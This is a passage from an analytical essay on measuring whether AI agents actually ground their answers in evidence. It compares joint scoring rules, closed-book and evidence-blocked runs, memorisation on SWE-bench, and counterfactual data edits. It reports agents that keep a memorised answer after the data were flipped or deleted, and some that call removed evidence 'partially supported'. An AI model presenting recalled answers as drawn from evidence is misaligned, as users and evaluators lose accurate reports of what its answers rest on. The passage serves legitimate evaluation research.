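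These rules can give the same run different scores. Suppose a system answers a HotpotQA question correctly and returns both gold sentences along with two others. FEVER's rule would give it full credit. Joint F1 would be 0.67, because precision is one half, and joint exact match would be 0. The result under KILT's rule would depend on whether the two gold pages came first.

### Joint scores for agents

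Some recent agent benchmarks have kept accuracy and evidence apart, and the reason they give is diagnosis. Yang and colleagues designed HippoCamp so that researchers could trace an error to search, to interpreting a file's contents or to reasoning. *PowerBench* (2026), which has 300 questions about power systems, uses evidence recall to distinguish missing evidence from a wrong calculation, and describes it as no substitute for accuracy. (Its "Joint Accuracy" has nothing to do with evidence. It means that every field of the answer is right.)

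Publishing separate scores helps with diagnosis, but that is no reason to leave out the joint score. The four cells are more useful for diagnosis than the averages, which don't show Agent B's 40 failures with complete evidence.

*EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn research tasks, computes the share of required evidence that an agent accessed, counting only the turns it answered correctly. The top two rows of the table give a similar score. If evidence counts only when complete, Agent A scores 45 out of 60, or 75%, and Agent B scores 5 out of 60, or 8%. An agent that answers very little correctly can still score 100%, so this score needs to be read alongside accuracy.

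Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) brought back full joint scoring for web agents in *EVIDENT*. They gave agents 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites and computed three nested rates. The first is the share of tasks that look successful from the answer alone. The second also requires that the necessary evidence appeared on the agent's screen, and the third further requires that this evidence supports the answer's main claims. On the 70 English tasks, Google's Gemini agent dropped from 87.14% on the first rate to 55.71% on the third, and OpenAI's GPT agent dropped from 70.00% to 51.43%. Gemini's lead shrank from 12 tasks to 3.

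One of their examples is a question about what the medical site WebMD says about burnout. The agent reported that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, but its screenshots showed only a search page with loosely related results such as "Diabetes Burnout" and did not contain that statement. Nam and colleagues attribute the answer to parametric knowledge. That explanation is convincing here, but the drop in the rates also includes answers that went beyond what the agent had seen for other reasons.

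An LLM judge assigned these marks from the recorded screenshots. It agreed with human annotators on 91.27% of labels across 126 trajectories, and most disagreements concerned evidence in images. The judge nearly always agreed with people about whether a task had succeeded, so the marks for the added requirements are the less reliable part of the score.

### An audit of agents that remember conversations

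*From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* shows how much a joint score depends on what evaluators count as grounded. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) present QEMem, a system that answers questions about long conversations by assembling evidence from stored records. They compared it with other such systems on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten conversations, and audited a sample of 240 questions that covered different question types, amounts of evidence, and right and wrong answers. They weighted the results to represent the whole benchmark.

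Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the judge. It did not know which system had written an answer, what the reference answer was or whether the answer had been marked correct. It split each answer into factual claims and compared them with passages from the original conversation. An answer was "fully grounded" if the passages supported every claim that could be checked. These are the results for answers also written with Opus 4.5, in percent except for the last row:

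| Measure | NEMORI | MemR³ | SimpleMem | QEMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully grounded | 55.4 | 58.9 | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| Fully grounded, correct or not | 62.2 | 66.4 | 82.3 | 77.7 |
| Fully grounded, counting only core claims | 76.7 | 75.8 | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| Individual claims supported | 91.2 | 92.5 | 93.3 | 89.6 |
| Claims per answer (number) | 4.90 | 5.75 | 2.38 | 2.73 |

QEMem's joint score is far above those of NEMORI and MemR³. Much of the lead comes from its shorter answers, because a single unsupported claim fails an answer and longer answers contain more claims. QEMem's rate of supported claims is the lowest of the four systems. If each claim had the same independent chance $p$ of being supported, an answer with $n$ claims would pass with probability $p^n$. This gives about 64% for NEMORI ($0.912^{4.90}$) and about 74% for QEMem ($0.896^{2.73}$), both close to the observed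 rates. When the judge considered only the claims that made up the final answer, the differences between the systems were not statistically significant.

More surprisingly, QEMem and SimpleMem have almost the same joint score, even though QEMem is about 10 points more accurate on the full benchmark (91.4% against 81.2%). Most of QEMem's extra correct answers seem not to be fully grounded. Answers that are correct but not fully grounded make up 17.9% of QEMem's total and, going by the reported rates, about 8% of SimpleMem's.

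That 17.9% doesn't measure how often the systems answered from memory. An answer can fall into this group because of one wrong date in an explanation, even if the conversation supports its main point. Conversely, a lucky guess that matched the conversation would pass, because the judge compared every system's answers with the same passages from the conversation, whether or not the system had retrieved them.

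The judge made mistakes. Li and colleagues inspected 29 disputed cases by hand and found 9 wrong judgments. In a separate check, changing the order of the passages altered 5 of 40 verdicts. Errors on this scale matter little for a lead of 14 points or more, but they make small differences, such as the one between QEMem and SimpleMem, impossible to interpret.

### What counts as complete evidence

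An evaluator first has to decide whether evidence means files the agent opened, passages that reached the model, or sources it cited, because the choice can greatly change the result. In the LoCoMo experiments, NEMORI retrieved records covering all the annotated conversation turns for 68.8% of questions. The text the model read also included summaries, and it contained all those turns word for word for only 16.2% of questions. NEMORI answered 80.7% of questions correctly, so the word-for-word definition would count most of its correct answers as lacking evidence, even though a summary may have contained everything it needed.

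Counting opened files rewards an agent that opens everything and reads little of it. Counting citations rewards an agent for naming sources it never opened, and penalizes one that reads carefully but cites only some of its sources. KILT has a version of this weakness. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that the supporting pages could come from a different system than the one that wrote the answer, and that this is hard to detect. *PowerBench* avoids choosing a single measure by computing recall separately for what an agent retrieved, read and cited.

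The gold evidence list causes as much trouble. With a minimal list, an agent loses points if it finds the same fact elsewhere. An exhaustive list is worse if the agent has to find all of it. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert annotator working on FEVER added 34 evidence sentences, most of them from lists of films. An agent that found only one good sentence would have a recall of 3%.

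The solution in FEVER and KILT is to store several acceptable sets and require only one of them. Write $G_{i1}, G_{i2}, \dots$ for the acceptable sets for question $i$, $R_i$ for the agent's evidence, and $c_i$ for whether the answer was correct. Then

$$\text{joint score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \cdot \max_k \mathbf{1}\left[G_{ik} \subseteq R_i\right],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the agent has every item in the set and 0 otherwise. For the Walmart question, one set might be the call transcripts, another the quarterly filings and a third a colleague's note, provided that each contains management's full explanation.

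Finding all the acceptable sets of evidence takes a lot of work. Ordinary FEVER annotators found 72.36% of the evidence that experts with no time limit found. After the competition, volunteers reviewed sentences that the teams had submitted for 618 claims and found 308 new evidence sets. Such reviews help but favour the systems whose output is reviewed, and the volunteers sampled more from the high-scoring teams. For KILT, extra annotation raised the average number of supporting pages per Natural Questions item from 1 to 1.57. Agreement between the annotators was low, at 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

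Nam and colleagues have annotators write down what an agent has to verify, such as the price and accident coverage of a protection plan, instead of listing pages. Any page that shows this information counts as evidence. Two people independently wrote such requirements for 50 tasks, and these matched on 48. This method requires a judge to decide whether the evidence meets the requirement, whereas a program could check a list of pages by comparing file names.

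When a model finds only part of the evidence, the safer rule is to withhold full credit until it has found all the evidence in one acceptable set. One FEVER claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. Verifying it requires one sentence placing the riots in Los Angeles County and another stating that this county is the most populous. If one sentence were enough, a model could read the first, supply the second fact from memory and get full credit, which a joint score should prevent. Requiring the whole set is too strict only if the set contains more than the answer needs.

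Searching the text an agent retrieved for the correct answer is an even weaker test than a single hit. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) compares three search services on 100 questions. With these services, the agent gave 57, 56 and 53 wrong answers even though the right answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved text. In one case, the question was how many wins the singer Blake Shelton had between 2015 and 2023. One snippet listed the five relevant seasons, but others nearby mentioned nine lifetime wins, and the agent answered nine. A short answer such as "5" can also appear in a text by coincidence, so an agent can pass this test without supporting evidence.

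F1 and exact match deduct for extra files, which is reasonable for a list of citations that a person has to check, but not for an agent searching a disk. FEVER's rule doesn't deduct for them, so UCL got credit under it that it didn't get under F1. For agents, it is probably better to require one complete set of evidence, ignore extra files in the joint score, and report the number of files opened separately, so that readers can still spot an agent that opens the whole disk.

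### Opening the right file and answering from memory

Even with a perfect gold list, a joint score shows only that the assistant accessed the right source or that the source supports the answer, depending on how the evaluator defines evidence. An assistant that opens the Walmart transcript but answers from memory is still counted in the top row of the table.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, showed that a joint score can be higher for the model that relies less on its stated evidence. They compared an existing HotpotQA model with a redesigned one that had to choose its supporting sentences first and could then use only those to answer. The existing model had the higher joint F1, 52.51% against 48.99%. But 11.55% of its answers came from outside the sentences it had selected, compared with 1.01% for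 the redesigned model. When they removed up to four of the selected sentences, 77.06% of the existing model's answers changed, compared with 84.58% of the redesigned model's.

The same problem affects current agents. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) point out that detecting an agent's exposure to an answer does not establish that its success depended on that exposure. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Claude agents' accuracy fell from 95% to 41% when a correct answer also had to respond to changes in the data.

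## Running the agent without the evidence

An assistant that opens the right Walmart transcript but answers from memory still gets full marks on a joint score. Evaluators can test how much it could have answered from memory by removing the evidence. A closed-book run, with no files or tools, measures what the model can answer unaided. In an evidence-blocked run, the tools still work but the documents that support the answer are gone, which shows how the agent behaves when it looks for evidence that isn't there.

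### A closed-book run, step by step

Suppose a firm wants to know how many of its analyst's questions the assistant could answer without the disk. It would proceed as follows:

1. Keep the questions, model version, reasoning settings, answer format, number of attempts and grading method the same as in the run with files.
2. Switch off every tool, including web access, and take any list of files out of the prompt, because a file name can give away an answer.
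3. Put each question to the model under two prompts, one that demands a best guess and one that lets the model reply that it doesn't know.
4. Count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.
5. Estimate how much of the score luck alone would produce, and subtract it.
6. Pair each question's result with its result in the run with files.

The choice of prompt can change the score considerably. In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026) compared prompts that force an answer with prompts that don't, using 56 questions about mostly Mexican financial regulation for which their search had found no documents. The difference was not statistically significant for eight of ten models, but Qwen3.8-27B scored 12.5 points higher when it had to answer, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 10.7 points higher. Forcing an answer comes closer to measuring everything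 a model knows, but it also produces more lucky guesses. If the prompt forces an answer in only one of the two runs (with and without evidence), the comparison mixes the effect of the evidence with the effect of the prompt.

Luck hardly matters for a question like the Walmart one, but it does for multiple choice. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $\kappa$ of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate $g$. Its accuracy $a$ is then $\kappa + (1-\kappa)g$, so

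$$\kappa = \frac{a - g}{1 - g}.$$

With four options and 40% accuracy, this gives (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%. Subtracting 25 points from 40% would give 15%, which is too low because the model guesses only on the questions it doesn't know.

The guessing test in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* shows how easily the estimate of luck can go wrong. The researchers withheld the documents and told the models always to answer, picking at random on yes/no questions. The six models averaged 11.2 points, of which the researchers attributed 3 to luck. For every model, their estimate of luck matches half the number of two-way questions the model got right. It should be half the number of two-way questions the model was asked, which is at least as large. GPT-5, for example, got 34 two-way questions right, so the researchers attributed 17 correct answers to luck. If the test contained 60 such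 questions, random guessing would get 30 right on average.

Luck therefore contributed at least three points. If luck explains all the correct answers to two-way questions, 5.1 points remain for memory, from questions such as who was the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction in 2014. Memory probably added 5 to 8 points on this benchmark, which is small next to the 80% or more that the best systems reach with the documents.

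### Known, learned, lost and never solved

Pairing the two runs sorts every question into one of four groups:

| | Correct with evidence | Wrong with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct closed-book** | Known | Lost |
| **Wrong or abstained closed-book** | Learned from evidence | Never solved |

Accuracy with evidence is the share of known and learned questions, and closed-book accuracy is the share of known and lost ones. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

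$$\text{gain from evidence} = \frac{\text{learned} - \text{lost}}{\text{number of questions}}.$$

The net gain doesn't show how many correct answers the model lost. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly without the files and 60 with them, it may have gained 20 correct answers and lost none, or gained 50 and lost 30. In the second case, the files are leading it to wrong answers on most of the questions it answered correctly without them.

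Hu and colleagues ran ten models on 98 questions, each with up to three passages of official text that, according to an audit by AI agents, contained every fact the answer needed. The models got 16 to 36 questions right without the passages and 95 to 98 with them. Three of the ten are shown here:

| Model | Known | Learned | Lost | Never solved | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 79 | 0 | 3 | 80.6 |
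| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 | 76 | 0 | 0 | 77.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 36 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 63.3 |

To check that such a gain isn't chance, Hu and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the learned and lost questions. If evidence made no difference, each of these questions would be equally likely to fall in either group. With six learned and none lost, the probability of a split that one-sided, in either direction, is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With 62 to 79 learned and none lost, chance is not a plausible explanation. The absence of lost questions is less impressive than it looks, though, because the ten models together gave only six wrong answers when they had the evidence, so at most six could have counted as lost.

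The closed-book prompt in this comparison let models abstain and the other prompt did not, which inflates the gain. Based on the test on the 56 questions, this accounts for perhaps ten points for some models, out of a gain of 63 to 81, so the conclusion still holds. It may not hold for the strongest models. Running inside agent software, Claude Opus 5 answered 54 of the same 98 questions closed-book, and Claude Fable 5 answered 65. Both the models and the set-up differed from the main comparison, so it's unclear how much of the increase comes from better memory.

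The "with evidence" column is valid only if the supplied passages contain the facts needed to answer the questions. Before their audit, Hu and colleagues had counted 135 questions as covered because a search returned sufficiently similar text. For 35 of these, the passages lacked some or all of the necessary facts. For nine of those 35, at least one model still answered correctly, often with a note that the fact came from outside the supplied texts, and the original scoring counted these answers as grounded.

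Models can also give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. When Hu and colleagues ran two models three times each, the verdict changed on 6 of 192 questions for one model and 16 for the other. It did not change on any of the 98 questions with full evidence. On harder tasks, where results vary more, a single pair of runs will put some questions in the wrong group, so it is better to repeat both runs and compare the share of successful attempts on each question.

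### Search benchmarks without search

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies closed-book testing to web-search agents, using six recent models and four benchmarks: BrowseComp (1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online), its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA (general assistant tasks), and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions). With all tools off, scores averaged 38.9% and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% (Kimi K2.6 on BrowseComp-ZH). MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp.

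These scores are pass@4, which counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is right. The paper's main results with search are avg@4, the average accuracy over four attempts. The two are related by

$$\text{avg@4} \;\le\; \text{pass@4} \;\le\; 4 \times \text{avg@4}.$$

MiniMax's closed-book pass@4 of 44.5% is therefore compatible with an average anywhere from 11.1% to 44.5%. If every question had the same chance of success on each attempt, the average would be about 14%. On BrowseComp, search raised MiniMax's pass@4 by 28.5 points. Subtracting the closed-book pass@4 from the avg@4 with tools, which is 60.4%, would understate that gain as 16 points because it mixes two different measures.

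Even when read correctly, the closed-book scores are high for questions that people wrote to require long searches. Many questions in Humanity's Last Exam, however, call for reasoning rather than looking things up, so a model that answers one correctly closed-book may have worked it out. Tools added only 5.8 to 9.0 points for three of the models on this exam.

The researchers also traced where the agents' search queries came from. In the agents they tracked, the key information in more than half of the queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved. The share passed 60% in later rounds. They take this as a sign that agents mostly look for support for their own guesses.

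That inference is weaker than the one from closed-book scores, because a good searcher also has to come up with ideas. One of the paper's questions describes a film company named after a 1970s financial method in which "each budget cycle starts from zero". A person would think of zero-based budgeting and then search for it. By the paper's definition, that query originates with the searcher, even though the searcher hasn't recalled the answer.

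After an agent retrieved a document supporting the answer, the evidence appeared in its reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time, depending on the model. Some of the ignored documents may have repeated facts the agent already had, but the rate is low enough to suggest that agents often overlook evidence they retrieve.

### Keeping the tools and removing the evidence

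*LiveBrowseComp* used BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp with a fixed library of labelled documents, for its evidence-blocked run. It removed every document labelled as supporting an answer, leaving only documents that were irrelevant or looked relevant but didn't help. Average pass@4 was 26.1% closed-book and 6.2% in the blocked run. All six models did worse with the remaining documents than with none, and MiniMax fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

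The researchers conclude that agents use search to confirm answers they already have, and go wrong when the results don't confirm them. They argue that a robust agent would discount the unhelpful results and keep its plausible answer.

But an agent that declines to answer without evidence would also score close to zero, and the two runs had different instructions. The closed-book prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. The default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation and to answer once they had collected enough information. The software required an answer only after 250 steps or when the model's input reached its maximum length. The grader marked replies with no definite answer as wrong. Pass@4 widens the difference, since a model that must guess gets four chances to be right, while one that abstains three times gets only one. The paper doesn't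 report how often agents abstained.

Low accuracy in a blocked run can be intended. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) built an assistant for research groups whose reading component has to find a supporting sentence before it answers. On 199 questions about scientific papers, the assistant scored 87.4%, compared with 38.7% for the bare model. When they removed the paper behind a question, the assistant abstained on about nine in ten of the questions it had got right with two Qwen models, and on eight in ten with the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Its blocked accuracy on those questions was therefore at most about 10% with the Qwen models and 20% with gpt-oss-20b.

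Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, published the kind of record that *LiveBrowseComp* lacks. They ran each question against an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, once with the gold passages and once without, and counted abstentions separately. These are some of their results on 257 questions from Natural Questions, in percent. The last three columns refer to the blocked run, and the remaining attempts ended with no answer:

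| Agent and set-up | Correct with evidence | Correct, blocked | Wrong, blocked | Abstained, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.8 | 5.8 | 69.6 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, tool reports that it found nothing reliable | 35.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 99.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.6 | 14.8 | 50.6 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.7 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.1 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, told to answer "unknown" without evidence | 54.9 | 22.2 | 50.6 | 21.4 |

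One added instruction nearly halved Opus 5.5's blocked accuracy, from 41.6% to 22.2%. Abstentions rose by 21 points and wrong answers hardly changed, so the model was mostly withholding answers it could have given. The second Qwen3-32B row is more extreme. Its accuracy dropped to zero, which looks like a total collapse until one notices that it had also stopped giving wrong answers. (The researchers triggered the tool's message themselves on exactly the blocked questions. Real detectors of failed searches did much worse.)

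The same study also partly supports the *LiveBrowseComp* team's reading. With the ordinary search tool, every agent gave more wrong answers than abstentions, and 65% of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. Search results seldom contain signs that an agent is on the wrong track. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any hint that no answer existed, such as a contradiction or a statement of uncertainty. Documents that merely looked relevant probably misled the agents in the *LiveBrowseComp* test fairly often too. We don't know how much of the 20-point drop came from this and how much from abstention, and none of the six *LiveBrowseComp* models appears in Chandradevan and colleagues' study.

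To find out, the researchers could take the questions each model answered correctly closed-book and sort its blocked attempts into five groups:

- the same correct answer
- an abstention
- a wrong answer taken from a retrieved document
- some other wrong answer
- an answer forced at the step or length limit

If the agents mostly abstained, they were withholding answers they couldn't confirm. If they mostly gave wrong answers taken from documents, search led them away from what they knew. A second blocked run that ended with the closed-book instruction to guess would test this further. A score near 26% would mean that the agents could still recall what they knew after searching.

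Even if the agent abstained, part of the researchers' account could still be right. The agent may think of a candidate answer from memory, look for support, find none and drop it. It is then searching for confirmation, but this is also what it should do when an analyst needs a source. Readers could therefore tell from the record whether the low score reflects a fault, but not where the agent's first idea came from.

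A blocked run also needs the answer removed everywhere, because deleting only the documents labelled as gold may leave it in others. Chandradevan and colleagues deleted every passage from the gold articles and any other passage containing the answer, then checked that nothing the agents received contained it. Fischer and colleagues point out that their test works only with outside network access turned off, since an agent can otherwise find the missing paper online. Changing that setting shifted accuracy by 17 to 21 points on the same questions.

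### Questions about recent facts

Evaluators can also try to write questions that a model's memory doesn't cover. *LiveBrowseComp*, released in May 2026, presents a benchmark of 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact from the 90 days before the team built it. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and the team left out widely reported events. Three checkers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and the team dropped a question if the checkers could replace every recent page. The team also dropped any question that any of three other people solved within half an hour.

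Closed-book accuracy was below 2% for every model tested. With search, the eleven models had an avg@4 of 28.0% to 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp, and each model scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions. Human searchers, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30% of BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. Since the two sets are about equally hard for people, the models' lower scores are good evidence that prior knowledge helps agents on BrowseComp.

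It's less clear how the knowledge helps. Agents may recall answers, but knowing a subject also helps them decide what to search for. If recalled answers were the main cause, models with high closed-book scores should have fallen furthest, as the researchers suggest. The published numbers don't show this clearly:

| Model | Closed-book pass@4 | BrowseComp avg@4 | Recent-fact avg@4 | Fall (points) |
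|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |

MiniMax's closed-book score is more than twice Kimi-K2.5's, but the two models fell by nearly the same amount.

The rankings also changed. GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh, and DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last to sixth. The reported rank correlation is 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new benchmark, and 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese version. Recalculating the first figure from the published scores gives 0.77, or 0.92 without DeepSeek v3.2. Most of the change in ranking comes from this one model, so the result is weak evidence that older benchmarks rank search agents wrongly.

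Question sets about recent facts also go out of date, because a model trained later in 2026 may have learned facts that were new when the team wrote the questions. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the closed-book run for each new model and replace questions as scores rise.

### Naming the buggy file without seeing the code

Closed-book success is common on coding benchmarks too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from twelve open-source Python projects. An agent normally gets a project's code and has to fix the bug. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the report and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 was right 76% of the time. Some reports include file paths, but o3 was still right 70% of the time on reports without paths or import statements.

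Models can find some of these files without remembering the particular bug, because programmers often name files after what they do, and a model that knows a project well can guess which file contains a feature. To estimate how much this explains, Liang and colleagues repeated the test on other tasks, again excluding reports that gave the file away. O3 scored 50% on newer reports from the same projects and 47% on reports from seven other popular projects. It scored about 20 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that models had learned something specific to its tasks, unless those files are easier to guess. Finding the file is only the first part of a repair, so these figures don't measure how often a model can fix the bug closed-book.

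More recent work has also found models recalling parts of the fix itself. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, gave models bug reports piece by piece, without any code, and had people check the replies for details that weren't in the prompt. Every model produced such details for more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests for over 18%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all three models it probed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less sign of memorisation. Within eight months, according to OpenAI, frontier models' pass rate on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to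 80.3%. The rise could be due to better models, exposure to the public tasks or both, and the pass rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

### From knowing an answer to using it

A correct closed-book answer does not prove that the agent answered from memory in the run with tools. An assistant that can recite Walmart's explanation may still open the transcript and follow it. Kimi-K3 answered 36 of the 98 regulatory questions correctly without the passages, but it could have taken all 36 answers from the passages when it had them. The known group contains the questions that the agent could have answered from memory. Evaluators have to change the evidence to learn whether it did.

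A low closed-book score also doesn't prove that an agent used the evidence. With tools, the agent may calculate the answer, find a leaked answer key, or see a name in a search result that helps it recall a fact it couldn't recall from the question alone. An agent can answer even recent-fact questions partly from memory, because only one of their clues has to be new. For example, one *LiveBrowseComp* question starts from a software flaw disclosed in 2026 and asks for the year of a similar flaw in an email marketing tool, which is 2020. An agent could look up the new flaw and recall the old one, and a closed-book run would not reveal this.

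Subtracting blocked accuracy from full accuracy gives a closer estimate of how much the supporting documents contribute, because the agent has the same tools in both runs. The difference still depends on what the agent does when it finds nothing. In Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment, blocking the gold passages lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy by 12.5 points under its ordinary prompt and by 32.7 points when it was told not to answer without evidence.

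## Changing the evidence or hiding the names

An evaluator can test whether the assistant used the Walmart call transcript by editing the transcript so that management credits higher prices, running the assistant again and checking whether the answer changes. Researchers call files edited this way counterfactual data. With identity blinding, the evaluator leaves the evidence alone but replaces "Walmart" with a meaningless label, so that the assistant can't connect the question with what it remembers about the company.

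### Why a single run can't settle the matter

The case for this extra work is Zhang and Li's proof that two agents can produce the same run on the original files and still respond differently to edited ones, so no grader can certify dependence from that run. The proof needs a small exception for an agent that reads nothing, because the contents of the files can't influence its answer. In that case, a single run is enough to rule out dependence.

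The proof also shows only what is possible. Perhaps nearly all real agents that quote the right line of a transcript would have followed that line even if it had said something else. If so, reading trajectories would be a good guide in practice, but establishing that would first require running agents on edited data.

### Three edited versions of each dataset

Zhang and Li ran this test on BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions based on published single-cell studies, which measure how active each gene is in thousands of individual cells. Of its 193 questions, only 22 have an answer that a single calculation on the supplied data can decide. For four of those, the data did not support the official answer, which left 18. For each question, the procedure was as follows:

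1. Fix in advance a reference statistic that determines which answer the data support, such as the cell type in which a gene is most active.
2. Make a null version, which leaves the supported answer unchanged. Zhang and Li shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the donors.
3. Make a withdrawal version, in which the data no longer support any answer. They deleted the gene in question, removed a comparison group or made the candidate groups equal in size.
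4. Make a flip version, which supports a different option. They swapped the values of two genes, moved a gene's activity to another cell type or removed some of the cells of one type.
5. Recompute the reference statistic on every edited file, and keep a version only if the statistic behaves as intended.
6. Pass all files, including the originals, through one program that strips out precomputed summaries and writes uniform file headers.
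7. Run the same agent on each version with the same prompt, in a fresh workspace with no web access. The agent records its answer, its confidence and whether the data support the answer.

The sixth step addresses leaks like the file name from which an agent recovered an edit. A closed-book run can't detect such a leak, because the agent needs both the question and the file to exploit it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes an extreme case, using a dataset that asks how two sentences relate. The researchers hid a code word in each sentence, and only the two words together revealed the label. A model given one sentence could do no better than chance, while a model given both could get every label right without understanding either sentence.

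The Claude agents gave the same answer on the original and null versions 98% of the time, as often as when they ran twice on the original. Higher rates of change after a withdrawal or a flip are therefore unlikely to be random variation.

### One gene, sixteen runs

The question about endothelial cells, which an agent answered with the deleted gene PECAM1, has four options: PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The reference statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. PECAM1 has the highest value in the original data. In the withdrawal version, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1. In the flip version, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that the data supported PAX7.

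All sixteen runs chose PECAM1 on the original data, and all sixteen chose it again after the deletion. They differed in other ways:

| Runs | After the deletion | After the swap | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (3) | PECAM1, with a statement that the data don't support an answer | PAX7 | Derived |
| GPT-5.6-Terra (2) | PECAM1, "partially supported" | PAX7 | Eliminated |
| GPT-5.6-Terra (1), Opus 5.5 (3), Sonnet 5 (3), GPT-5.6-Sol (3), Biomni (1) | PECAM1, "partially supported" | PECAM1 | Recalled |

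The benchmark's scoring rule gave all sixteen runs full marks after the deletion. After the swap, it gave full marks to the eleven runs that ignored the new data and zero to the five that followed it.

Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) combines the three results. Write $E$ for the original data, $E_w$ for the withdrawal version, $E_f$ for the flip version, $a(\cdot)$ for the agent's answer on a version, $c^*$ for the official answer and $c'$ for the answer that the flipped data support. Then

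$$\text{EGA} = \Pr\big[\,a(E) = c^* \;\text{and}\; \big(a(E_w) \neq a(E) \;\text{or the agent flags } E_w\big) \;\text{and}\; a(E_f) = c'\,\big].$$

Flagging a version means stating that the data don't support an answer. On the PECAM1 question, accuracy is 16/16 and EGA is 3/16.

The same pairs of runs divide accuracy into parts:

| | Follows the flip | Keeps the original answer after the flip |
|---|---|---|
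| **Changes its answer or flags the withdrawal** | Derived (counts towards EGA) | Reacts to withdrawal only |
| **Keeps its answer without flagging** | Eliminated | Recalled |

A fifth part consists of correct answers that changed to a third option, or to no answer, after the flip. The parts are named for patterns of behaviour, and Zhang and Li note that they did not observe recall or elimination inside any run.

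### Results on the 18 questions

These are the results for all six combinations of model and agent software, in percent:

| Agent | Accuracy | Accuracy without data | Flips followed | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |
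| Biomni with Sonnet 5 | 100 | – | 67 | 39 |

The three Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy with the data, 83% without, and 41% EGA. After a withdrawal, their average benchmark score was still 77%. They said the question couldn't be answered from the data in only 35% of withdrawal runs, and in 84% of those they gave the official answer anyway. After a flip, they followed the new data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

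Haiku has the lowest accuracy and the highest EGA. It leads partly because EGA counts any change of answer after a withdrawal as a reaction, even a random guess. Under a stricter version that requires an explicit flag, all the agents score between 17% and 28%.

EGA can also be too strict. Suppose an agent finds PECAM1 missing, measures the other three genes, sees that none of them marks endothelial cells and chooses PECAM1. If exactly one option is right, this is a sound inference from the data, but without a flag it doesn't count towards EGA. About one in five correct runs fits this elimination pattern, and counting them would bring the Claude average close to 60%. In some of these runs, the agent may have ruled out the other options from memory, since all three are well-known markers of other cell types, but we can't tell from the pattern alone. Whether an agent follows a flip is therefore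 a better measure of dependence than how it responds to a withdrawal, which mostly tests whether it admits that evidence is missing.

### An "insufficient data" option

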